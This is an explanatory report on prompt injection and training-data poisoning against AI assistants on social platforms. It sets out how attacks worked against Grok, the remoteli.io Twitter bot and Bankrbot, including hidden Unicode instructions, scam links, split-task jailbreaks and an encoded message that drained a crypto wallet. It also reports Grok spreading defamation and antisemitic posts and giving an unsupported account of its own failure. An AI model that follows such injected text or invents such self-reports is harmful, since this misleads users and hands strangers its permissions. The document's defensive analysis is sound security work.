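# Prompt injection and training-data poisoning against AI systems on social platforms

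## How social platforms use language models, and who writes what the models read

Prompt injection and data poisoning are both ways to change an AI system's behavior by writing text that it will take in. Injected text reaches the system while it is handling a request, whereas poisoned data reaches it earlier, in the material it learns from. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, only to write somewhere the system will later read, and social platforms offer many such places. Reddit alone draws on more than 25 billion posts and comments, according to Axios' *Reddit expands "community intelligence" ad strategy* (2026).

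Social platforms now use language models to answer questions in public threads, help people regain access to locked accounts, judge whether posts break the rules and carry out tasks for users. Much of the text these models read is written by strangers.

### What a model does with text

A language model is a program that receives text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process to build an answer. X, formerly Twitter, describes its assistant Grok in roughly these terms on a help page. The predictions depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training.

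The text a model reads before it responds is called its context. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions about role, tone and limits from the operator, the company that runs the service. The user's request comes next. Often the surrounding software also looks up relevant posts or web pages and adds them, which is called retrieval. The operator, the user and whoever wrote the retrieved text may not know one another, but the model receives their words as a single sequence.

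An agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. At each step, the model receives a task, a description of the available tools and the results of its earlier actions. It then produces either ordinary prose or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its details. Other software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context. To send a message, for example, the model writes a request to send it, and the software carries out that request unless something stops it.

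Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, put the agent's choice into a formula. With the notation simplified, it is

T = A(S, U, C)

where A is the agent, S the system prompt, U the user's request, C the material fetched from outside, and T the resulting tool call (or no call at all). In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and places a hostile instruction in U. In indirect prompt injection the user is honest and the attacker's instruction sits in C, for instance in a web page or an email. Either way the attacker leaves A, S and the tools untouched. Data poisoning is the attack that changes A.

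Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over bulk text and adjusts its weights to improve its predictions. The result can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes it with smaller and more selected material, such as model answers, human ratings and conversations with users. According to X, Grok's pretraining used publicly available data and datasets that human reviewers had curated. X says it may also give public posts and users' exchanges with Grok to xAI, Grok's developer, for training and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). xAI invites users to rate answers, and it may train on a rated conversation even if the user has opted out.

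After training, the weights in most chat assistants stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, so nothing the model reads in a conversation changes them. There are exceptions. X warns users that features such as its recommendations, which run on Grok, learn from their interactions, and that a deployed model can still learn in normal use even if they opt out of training.

Poisoned training data may shift a model's behaviour broadly. It may also plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate for both injection and poisoning, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. This rate depends heavily on whether the attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker adjusted them to the defence being tested.

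### The uses as of late 2026

| Use | Who can write what the model reads | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public reply account (Grok on X; Meta AI on Threads, in a test) | The user who tags it, the authors of posts in the thread, and anyone whose post or page a search finds | Reply in public |
| Private assistant (Meta AI) | The user, other members of a group chat, authors of public posts, sellers with listings | Answer in private, recommend products and places |
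| Account support (Meta) | Whoever opens the chat, in some cases without logging in | Reset passwords, change contact details and settings, file reports |
| Answers drawn from posts (Reddit Answers) | Anyone who posts or comments | Summarise posts and link to them |
| Ranking and moderation | The people whose posts and accounts the system ranks or judges | Affect reach, flag scams, remove content, end revenue sharing |
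| Agents (Grok Bot, Muse, business agents, outside tools) | The user or customer, and the author of whatever the agent opens | Search, answer messages, carry out tasks of several steps |

Grok's reply account is the most exposed of these, and researchers have studied it most closely. Since August 2025, any X user has been able to request a reply by writing "@grok" in a post. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million such posts in the last seven days of that month, and found that Grok answered about 62% of requests between mid-August and mid-November. In a sample of 41,735 interactions, about half were requests for information and 21.7% were requests to check a fact. Fact-check requests were more common deep in a conversation. They matter here because the person asking often did not write the text being checked. Most individual replies reach few people,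 though, and half had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours.

Meta has been testing a similar account on Threads. Social Media Today reported in May 2026 that users with public accounts in the test countries can tag @meta.ai in a post or reply. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* raised the possibility that users would manipulate it the way X said they had manipulated Grok. Threads users can mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts, but neither changes what the model reads.

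A private assistant is safer in one respect, since a bad answer reaches only one person, but other people still write some of what it reads. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the announcement of the model behind Meta AI, describes a test of "side chats" in which a member of a group chat gets a private answer based on the group's discussion, so the other members write part of the model's context. Meta AI also shows public posts by people who know a place, and in shopping mode it searches Facebook Marketplace, where sellers write the listings.

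With account support, by contrast, only a user can start a chat with Meta's assistant, according to Meta's *Customer support* page, so a stranger's post is not the obvious way to attack it. But an attacker can start a chat directly. When Meta launched the assistant worldwide in March, it listed password resets and profile changes among the assistant's functions, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram (Meta, 2026). Meta had also begun offering the assistant, in selected cases in the US and Canada, to people who could not log in. Because locked-out owners cannot prove ownership by logging in, Meta must use other checks to distinguish them from thieves. Within three months of the launch, Meta disclosed that attackers had abused the support chatbot to take more than 20,000 Instagram accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*).

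Reddit Answers, the platform's own question-answering tool, takes a question in plain language and returns a summary of relevant posts by Reddit users, with links to posts and communities, as Android Authority's *Reddit Answers is Reddit's answer to Google AI Overviews* (2024) described at its launch. The tool's answers also appear beside ordinary threads. A user reading a family-medicine forum in the Reddit app found suggested answers there, and the tool went on to suggest heroin and kratom for managing pain, according to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*. Moderators could not opt their forums out. There is no sign that anyone planted the advice. It came from ordinary posts, which suggests that a comment passes through few checks before it appears in an official-looking answer.

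When platforms use models to rank or moderate content, the people who write that content have a stake in the result. In July, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X had used Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme. Meta plans to hand more content enforcement to AI systems, which in early tests caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had found. It plans to keep people in a key role for the most serious decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta does not specify which of these systems are language models. This matters because a classifier that outputs only a score does not follow instructions in the text it reads, though a scammer can still word a post or message to avoid detection.

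Agents are the newest group. In August 2026 an update tied Grok Bot, an agent built on Grok, more closely to X so that it could carry out multi-step tasks there. GadgetBond's *Grok Bot now works with X* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for a summary of recent bookmarks, which are usually other people's posts. By October it could also search posts and brand mentions for marketers (Hutchinson, 2026, *X’s Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*). Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal agent meant for everyone, and TechRadar's *Meta's Muse just slipped into some Instagram users DMs* reported that the agent was offering some users travel plans and meal preparation based on their activity. Businesses can have their own agent answer customers on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger (Hale, 2026, *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru*), in which case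 the customer writes the input.

Some agents come from outside the platform. On October 17, 2026, Meta's automated protections took the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, offline. A Meta spokesperson called this a mistake and traced it to a tool running on Claude, Anthropic's model. *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the earlier volume. In this incident, which was not an attack, an outside agent took in strangers' text at speed under a well-known account, and an automated defence could not distinguish it from a hostile bot.

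### One post, three paths

Suppose a user posts publicly on X that the last ferry to a certain island now leaves at six.

When someone replies to a post and tags @grok to ask whether it is true, the post enters the context of that one answer. If the post included an instruction aimed at the assistant, it would take effect then, and the post's author could see the result and try again. The damage is quick but limited, because the next person's question starts from a fresh context. It is also comparatively easy to clean up, by deleting the post and the reply. When Mei and colleagues spot-checked Grok replies that had disappeared within two days, the post that prompted them had usually gone too. But if an agent has already acted on a post, deleting the post does not undo the action.

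A week later, a traveller who has never seen the post asks Grok about ferries. Grok can search public X posts and the web before it answers, and the post turns up among the results. Nobody pointed Grok to the post this time, so it had to compete with the ferry company's timetable and everything else on the subject. But it can reach every user who asks something similar for as long as it stays findable. The post may carry a hidden instruction, which makes this indirect injection, or it may just give the wrong time, in which case Grok does what the user wanted but uses bad information. Ying and colleagues use the verb "poison" for planting text in retrieved pages, but this doesn't change the model's weights, so it is not data poisoning in the strict sense. Deleting the post or making the account private takes it out of future answers, but it is hard to notice which post was responsible, and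 copies elsewhere survive.

Next year a developer trains a new model. X may have shared the ferry post with xAI, together with metadata such as its engagement figures, unless the author opted out or made the account private. Developers get posts from other platforms through contracts. TechRadar's *Reddit to add new AI tool* recounted that Reddit agreed in 2024 to let OpenAI train on its posts and comments. During training the post changes the weights very slightly, along with an enormous amount of other text, and most likely has no noticeable effect. This path is slower and less certain for an attacker, because the post may never make it into the training set and the attacker may wait months to find out. But if a planted pattern does take hold, it is present wherever the model is used, including in products with no connection to the platform, and it needs no search or tag to bring it up.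 Deleting the original post doesn't change the trained model. The developer must first discover that something is wrong, then train again, either from an earlier point or against the unwanted behaviour. A backdoor is harder to discover because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

### Jailbreaks and the operator's own hand

In a jailbreak, a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules, usually to get an answer those rules forbid. The person who writes the text also gets the result, whereas indirect injection and poisoning affect somebody else's conversation. Direct injection is harder to separate from jailbreaking because the attacker is the user in both, and people often use the terms interchangeably. The most useful way to distinguish them is probably by target. A jailbreak targets limits on what the model may say, while direct injection targets the job the operator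 has given it, such as checking who owns an account before changing it. Even this test is less reliable on a public reply account, where an answer that one user elicits appears under the platform's name to everyone in the thread.

Operators can also change a model's behaviour themselves, by editing the system prompt, choosing different training data or preferring certain sources in retrieval. In July 2025 Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts. Around the same time, the researcher Simon Willison found that Grok looked up posts by X's owner, Elon Musk, before answering questions about controversial subjects. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) took the lookups as evidence of Musk's control over the platform. They show that his posts entered the model's context without any outsider planting them, but not whether anyone at xAI intended this. Engadget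 noted that X has blamed some of Grok's more prominent failures on manipulation by users. Outsiders who see only the replies can rarely settle such a dispute, because they would need the full context of each answer and the history of the system prompt and training data, most of which only the operator holds.

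## Why an assistant obeys text it was only asked to read

Suppose the ferry post on X has a second sentence instructing any AI system that reads it to recommend a certain water taxi. A user tags Grok under the post and asks only whether the ferry time is right. A human assistant would see that the second sentence came from a stranger and had nothing to do with the job. A language model may recommend the water taxi anyway, because of how software assembles its input and what its training rewarded.

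### One sequence of tokens

Before the model runs, a program called a tokenizer turns the whole context, from the system prompt to a stranger's post, into a list of integers, one for each token. The model receives this list, which preserves the order of the tokens but doesn't separately record who wrote each one or what authority that person had.

To choose the next token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Every token in the context can affect the result, and the model applies the same arithmetic to tokens from a stranger's post as to those from the operator. No program first reads the instructions and fixes them, then treats everything else only as data.

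Chat software labels the parts of the model's input with reserved tokens that mark where the system prompt begins, where the user's turn begins and, in many systems, where search results begin. These labels help only because the model was trained on many examples in which text after one label mattered more than text after another. The model has learned a tendency to weight the text accordingly, but no other part of the software enforces the difference. Text that looks enough like a real instruction can outweigh that tendency.

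Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022 after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. In an SQL injection, a visitor types part of a database command into a web form, and careless software pastes the entry into a command of its own and runs the result. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the entry separately, so that the database works out the command's structure first and then treats the entry only as a value. The same solution doesn't work for a language model, because it usually receives instructions and the material it is asked to read through one channel, and it has to let the meaning of that material affect its answer in order to summarise or check it.

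### What training rewards

Post-training makes the problem worse in one way, by teaching the model to comply with text that has the form of a request. Developers show the model many requests paired with good answers, and they reward answers that carry out the request. In much of this training material, the request and the text to work on are in the same message, as when a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation, so a sentence's position is a poor guide to whether it is an instruction.

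Developers also train models to give the operator's text priority and to disregard instructions in fetched material. This reduces the problem, but the model cannot disregard every instruction it finds there, because the user may want some of them followed. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with a line asking for the completed report to be sent to a certain address. That line is only something to mention if the user wants a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asks an agent to carry out the document's instructions.

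Whether an instruction is an attack also depends on who sent it. An email asking for details of a share offering may be a routine request from a colleague or an identically worded attack by an outsider. Chang and colleagues conclude that nobody can classify an instruction as an injection from the instruction alone, because the answer depends on the user's task and on which sources the system trusts. A model has to make this judgement each time, mostly from text that the attacker has partly written.

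### Direct and indirect injection in symbols

Write ⊕ for joining one text to the next. With S, U and C again standing for the system prompt, the request and the fetched material, the model receives S ⊕ U ⊕ C. It writes its output Y one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

p(Y | S ⊕ U ⊕ C) = p(y₁ | S ⊕ U ⊕ C) × p(y₂ | S ⊕ U ⊕ C ⊕ y₁) × …

Now let *a* be a text that an attacker adds. The two forms of injection are then:

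Direct: S ⊕ (U ⊕ *a*) ⊕ C

Indirect: S ⊕ U ⊕ (C ⊕ *a*)

The brackets show who wrote what, but they disappear when the software builds the sequence, because joining texts gives the same result however they are grouped. The model receives S, U, *a*, C in the direct case and S, U, C, *a* in the indirect one. The sequences differ only in their order and in the labels between the parts, which the model takes into account only because it has learned to.

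Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so an attack changes the odds of an output but rarely guarantees it. If G is the set of outputs that would suit the attacker, the attack works to the extent that adding the attacker's text *a* raises the probability of G. Experimenters estimate that probability when they report an attack success rate. The text *a* does not have to be an instruction, and in one of the cases below it was not.

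Greshake and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier demonstrations had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake's team pointed out that once an application searches the web or reads email, an attacker can influence it without opening a conversation with it. They tried this on several systems, including Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. In one demonstration, text hidden in a web page led the assistant to try to coax the user into giving their real name. The team also listed social media posts among the places an attacker could leave text for a search to find.

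### Assistants that reply in public

The first well-known case on a social platform came a few months before that paper. In September 2022, remoteli.io, a site for remote jobs, was running a Twitter bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer tweets about remote work. The bot's context held a short instruction to respond positively, followed by the tweet. Users discovered that they could mention remote work and then give the bot a different task. They got it to publicly accept responsibility for the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster and to disclose its instructions.

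In another reply, the bot threatened to overthrow the president unless he supported remote work. The injected text had evidently not replaced the operator's system prompt, because the reply fitted both. Hundreds of people tried the trick, and the bot soon went offline. An outside company ran it, so taking it down was not really Twitter's decision. This was direct injection, since the bot was answering the same people who wrote the hostile tweets.

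By February 2025, X had its own assistant that was vulnerable to indirect prompt injection. xAI had just put Grok 3 on the platform, where it apparently searched for relevant posts each time it responded. In *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2025) called this one of the most hostile settings he could imagine for such attacks. He described a demonstration by Fabian Stelzer, who had published a post containing an invented word and an instruction. When someone later used that word in a question, Grok found the post and replied with a haiku praising an AI product.

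Stelzer had written the instruction in decorative Unicode characters, which Willison at first mistook for a language such as Thai. Chang and colleagues distinguish between whether a person can see injected text and whether a person can understand it. Anyone could see Stelzer's post, but a moderator might not have recognised it as an instruction, even though the model could read it easily.

Hardly anyone types an invented word by accident, so the post had no competition in the search results but also almost no potential victims. The demonstration showed that Grok would follow instructions in a stranger's post once it had retrieved the post, but not how many people such a post could reach. Willison mentions no response from X or xAI.

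In September 2025 an employee of the payments company Stripe put a line in his LinkedIn profile asking any AI system that read it to include a recipe for flan. He later shared an email from a recruiter that contained one. The recruiter's software, which LinkedIn did not run, had apparently read the profile to personalise a message and followed the line as an instruction. A single screenshot cannot rule out that the recruiter added the recipe as a joke, but the explanation fits how such tools work.

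The tool's output in this case went to the person who had planted the text, and the only harm was embarrassment for the sender. LinkedIn had no obvious role, because the message came from a third party's tool, and no action by the company became public. Still, the case shows that when people write a profile for one audience on one site, unknown software elsewhere may copy it into a model's context.

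### A scam link and an ordinary question

In September 2025 the security company Guardio described a scheme in which scammers used Grok to publish links that X's advertising checks had missed. The scammers paid to promote video posts, often with adult content as bait. They left the link out of the main text, which X would have checked, and put it in the small source field under the video, which X apparently did not scan. An account that Guardio believed the scammers controlled then asked Grok, in a reply, where the video came from.

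Grok read the post, including the source field, and published the link in a form that people could click. Some of these links led to fake verification pages and to software that steals information. The reply also made the link more credible, because it came from an account that X runs and many users trust. Some of the promoted posts had received millions of views, by Guardio's count. Guardio reported the problem to X and heard informally that an engineer working on Grok had received the report. X did not announce a fix at the time.

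This may not have been prompt injection. Any viewer might have asked the same question. The post contained no instruction to Grok, hidden or otherwise, and the link was where a video's source belongs. Grok answered accurately, as it was meant to. If an injection must contain an instruction that the model wrongly follows, this was not one. It would also be hard to place in the taxonomy of Chang and colleagues, which classifies injected instructions.

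A broader definition counts any text that enters a model's context and makes it act against the wishes of its operator or user. The scheme meets that definition. The user who asked was probably part of the scheme and got what they wanted, but the answer went against the wishes of X, which has advertising checks to keep such links off the platform. In the notation above, *a* was a link, and adding it raised the probability of the attacker's preferred output from almost zero to near certainty. If an innocent viewer had asked the same question, the answer would have gone against the user's interests as well.

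The broader definition doesn't have to count every false statement in a post as an injection. A post with the wrong ferry time makes the assistant mistaken, while the scam post made Grok do something that X was trying to prevent advertisers from doing. Grok's reply would have been harmful even though it was true. The case belongs at the edge of the category, and it supports the view that injection is more than instructions hidden in data. It also matters for defence, because a filter for suspicious instructions would have found nothing, but a check on the links in Grok's replies might have caught the scam.

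### Accusations from users' profiles

In posts on August 11, 2026, Grok falsely accused Elon Musk of viewing child sexual abuse material and called for his assassination. Both statements came from text in users' own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). Users had asked Grok to repeat the text, a method IBTimes UK had reported three days earlier. The posts spread widely.

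This case is almost the reverse of the scam link. The instruction was stated openly in the request, and the fetched profile held only the words to repeat. The same person could write both. That makes the case close to a jailbreak, because the user got Grok to say something it would presumably have refused to compose on request. Splitting the task in two seems to have been enough to avoid a refusal. Repeating a profile is generally harmless, and Grok may have treated the offensive words as a quotation because they came from the profile. But a reader who sees only Grok's reply, or a screenshot of it, can't tell that it is a quotation.

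InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Futurism's reporting, wrote that when users asked Grok what had happened, it blamed a prompt injection and described the accusation as a system error with no evidence behind it. The explanation is plausible, but it came from the chatbot, not the company. A language model answers such a question by composing a likely account from its context and training, not by inspecting a record of its own software, and by then Grok's context could include users' posts about the incident. It is not publicly documented whether X or xAI changed anything afterwards.

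### Changes on xAI's own side

Grok produced equally strange output in three episodes in 2025, and xAI traced all three to changes that it or its staff had made to S or the software that assembles it. An outsider's text alters U or C instead.

The mildest case came in February, when Grok briefly stopped using sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users found an instruction to do this in its system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking for confirmation.

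In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about other subjects. Someone had again edited its prompt. xAI called this "an unauthorized modification" in a statement LAist later quoted. The company said the edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, in breach of internal policy. xAI then published Grok's system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, added controls on who could change it and promised constant monitoring.

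The antisemitic posts of July are harder to attribute to either xAI's instructions or users' prompts alone. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI updated the prompt on Sunday, July 6, to tell Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". Fortune (2025) reported on Tuesday, July 8, that users had noticed a shift to the right in Grok's answers, which one expert attributed to the new instructions. Grok was praising Hitler that same day. The Decoder reported that Musk blamed users' prompts and described Grok as too compliant and too easy to manipulate.

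Several days later xAI gave a different explanation. It blamed an update to the software that prepares the input for Grok's reply account, saying the update had "triggered an unintended action" (quoted in Lawler, *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*). xAI said the update had added outdated instructions to the context for about 16 hours. Some of them encouraged Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about causing offence. As a result, the company said, Grok had followed the lead of earlier posts in a thread even when they were extremist. xAI removed the old code and said the underlying model was not the cause.

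Musk's account and xAI's are partly compatible. Users did supply hateful posts, and Grok did echo them. But xAI's own instructions had increased the influence of such posts on Grok's output, so the same bait would probably have achieved less a week earlier. PolitiFact likewise concluded that both Grok's training, including how xAI told it to respond, and the material it drew on had probably played a role.

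xAI's explanation deserves more weight than Musk's because it is specific about the time and the instructions, and because the company was admitting a fault of its own. Outsiders still have no way to verify it. Publishing the system prompt in May had apparently not been enough to reveal the problem, since other software could add lines to the context that were not in the published file. Grok offered an explanation in July too, and credited "Elon's recent tweaks", as The Decoder noted. That is no better as evidence than its talk of prompt injection a year later.

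### How common injected text is on the web

These incidents came to light because Grok and the bots answered in public. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied how often people plant such text. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, searched for them and then validated the matches, because many pages that contain such phrases are tutorials or news stories about the attack.

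They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages and eleven hosts per million. Two services that scan internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the texts. Of the Common Crawl pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in user comments and similar contributions, spread over 81 hosts.

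That last figure is weak evidence about social platforms, because Common Crawl captures few social media feeds and little content that requires a login. The search also relied on a list of ordinary English phrases, so it would have missed two of the Grok cases. Stelzer used decorative characters, which would not have matched the list, and the scam posts contained no instruction. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their count as a lower bound.

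They also sorted the full set of injections by apparent aim. One text could have several aims, so the counts overlap.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts | What the text tries to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Mostly to make the model produce nonsense |
| Protection of data | 4,093 | 1,795 | To stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material |
| Detection of AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | To make an automated visitor reveal itself |
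| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | To override the task, for no evident purpose |
| Reputation | 1,521 | 139 | To promote a product, page or person |
| Theft of information | 13 | 10 | To extract the system prompt or other secrets |

A large share of these texts are defensive attempts by site owners to obstruct or expose programs that copy their pages, and 151 of them are addressed to social media bots in particular. The LinkedIn flan recipe is the same kind of text. Fewer texts are meant to gain something from the reader's model. The reputation group includes 502 texts written to get a positive review and 48 written to promote a job candidate, the latter on 23 hosts. Attempts to steal information are very rare in this sample, but when an assistant can move money or change accounts, the model's access matters more than the number of attempts.

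Human visitors would rarely notice the injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments in the code and the headers a server sends with each page. Others were displayed, but in tiny type or in the same colour as the background. Some were in the metadata that social and messaging platforms use to build link previews, so a shared link could carry them from an outside site onto a platform.

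To test whether injections work, Khodayari and colleagues chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 attempts. The models followed the injected text in about 1.6% of them. The rate was 3.9% when the software had reduced the page to plain text, 1.1% when the models received the page's HTML code, and 0.2% when they received the server's complete response. Part of the difference arises because the code contains clues that a passage is hidden, and plain text removes them. Another part arises because the longer formats exceeded what some models could take in, and about a quarter of the attempts with the complete response ended in an error.

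Small models were the most susceptible, at 8% on plain text, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the other groups. Posts on a social platform probably reach an assistant in something close to plain text, so the higher figures may be more relevant. All of these rates come from a test with a single task and no tools, using texts that people had written for any machine that might read them. An attacker who adapts a text to one assistant, and who can read its public replies and try again, should succeed more often.

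Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT series followed the injected text in only 5 of 800 attempts, and they pointed out the injection in a quarter of all their attempts. But in six attempts across the whole experiment, a model identified the malicious instruction and followed it anyway, in some cases by switching to German as instructed.

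## When the assistant can move money, change accounts or reach private data

A web page that gets a model to switch to German causes a nuisance. The same weakness is more harmful when the model requests a payment or a password reset, because other software then carries out the request. That software typically checks that the request is well formed and that the agent may use the tool, but it often cannot tell whose text led the model to make the request. A stranger who can get the model to make a request can therefore often use the agent's permissions.

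The notation used earlier can express this. If h(T) is the harm that follows when software executes the tool call T, the expected harm from one answer is

Σ p(T | S ⊕ U ⊕ C) × h(T)

added up over all the calls the model could make. An injection raises the probability of a harmful call. Connecting a new tool adds calls to the sum, some of them with a large h, even if the model is no easier to fool than before. A check in the surrounding software that blocks a call brings its h down to zero, however likely the model is to write it.

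A low attack success rate offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At the rate of 5 in 800 that Khodayari and colleagues found for commercial models, an attacker would have an even chance after 111 attempts and a 96% chance after 500. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will probably fail again, but an attacker can reword it after each failure. Attackers are more likely to make hundreds of attempts when the assistant controls something valuable, such as a wallet holding $200,000.

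### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority and can be induced to use it for someone who has none. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. Its users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on its own use, so the staff let it write to files in its home directory, which also held the billing records.

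One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had some authority from the user and some from the staff, and its request to the operating system didn't show which it was using. Hardy points out that the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to keep a list of their names up to date.

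Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would supply a capability for the output file, and the staff would supply one for the statistics. Typing the name of the billing file would then give no access to it.

The operator gives a platform assistant tools, the user may give it access to an account, and strangers supply text that should carry no authority. An assistant that could previously only reply with text can become a confused deputy once the operator connects it to a payment tool, even if the model hasn't changed.

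Language models are also harder to fix than Hardy's compiler. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, and argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with a language model. A programmer can make a compiler declare whose authority it is using, but has no reliable way to make a model do the same.

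David C advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools. This is a worst case, since most injections fail, but it is a sensible way to judge a product before launch because it requires no estimate of how often the model will be fooled.

### Three ingredients for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. He advises users to avoid combining all three.

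On a social platform, the private data might be a user's messages or earlier conversations with the assistant. The untrusted content is anything a stranger can put in front of the model. The way to send data out is easier to overlook, because loading an image or opening a web page can do it as well as an email or a message can. Both actions send a request to whoever runs the server, and the address in that request can contain information, so an assistant can send out private data while it seems only to be reading.

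Removing any one of the three stops this kind of theft. The incidents with Grok's public replies were mostly embarrassing, partly because the reply account handles mostly public material and so had little private data for an attacker to extract. A private chat with the same model contains much more private data.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such leaks, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. The companies fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left. The models could still be fooled, but the attacker no longer received the data.

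The three ingredients don't cover every misuse of an agent, because an attacker who wants to move money or take over an account may not need to read any private data. The confused deputy describes those cases better, including the two that follow.

### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

Bankr is a cryptocurrency service that people can operate in plain language, including by tagging its account, Bankrbot, in posts on X. On May 4, 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from a wallet assigned to Grok. The recipient had no right to them. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse* (2026) valued the tokens at roughly $155,000 to $200,000 at the time, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in an incident monitor, put the lower end at $150,000.

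Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. A Bankr developer who uses the name 0xDeployer said that whoever controls the X account controls its wallet, and that Bankr and xAI staff do not control the wallet. This rule is reasonable for a person's account, because normally only the owner can post from it. But Grok's account answers requests from the public, so a stranger can influence what it posts without knowing its password.

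The attacker seems to have prepared the wallet beforehand. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the attacker reportedly sent it a Bankr Club Membership token, a unique digital item that works as a membership card. CryptoSlate reported only that the token was in the wallet before the theft and had apparently expanded the wallet's transfer privileges within Bankr. If both accounts are right, the attacker expanded those privileges by sending the wallet the token. Blockchain wallets generally accept incoming tokens without the owner's approval, so nobody at xAI would have had to agree.

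The attacker then posted an encoded message and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained the translation, which tagged Bankrbot and asked for a transfer. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens. The attacker's post is no longer available, so this part of the account is based on other people's posts and the public record of the transfer.

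Bankrbot correctly identified Grok's account as the source of the order, so a stronger check of the sender's identity would also have passed it. The mistake was to infer that the account's owner wanted the transfer. In Hardy's terms, Bankrbot had authority over the wallet and used that authority for someone who had none, because the request arrived under Grok's name.

Grok did something more ordinary when it translated a message, and the result would have been harmless if no other program had been watching for orders. In the later incident, when Grok repeated accusations from users' profiles, the attacker's words again carried more authority because they came from Grok's account. The transfer was different because Bankrbot executed it automatically, whereas people reading the accusations could doubt them.

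The theft fits the broad definition of prompt injection, but CryptoSlate considers it mainly a failure of controls, with good reason. A better model might have recognised the translated message as a payment order and declined to publish it, but a spending limit or a list of approved recipients would have reduced or stopped the loss even if both models had behaved as they did.

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing an injection to another. When Bankr rewrote the agent, it left this block out.

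Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. 0xDeployer also pointed to settings that owners can use, including one that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X. These settings help less when a service creates a wallet automatically, because the owner may not know there is anything to configure.

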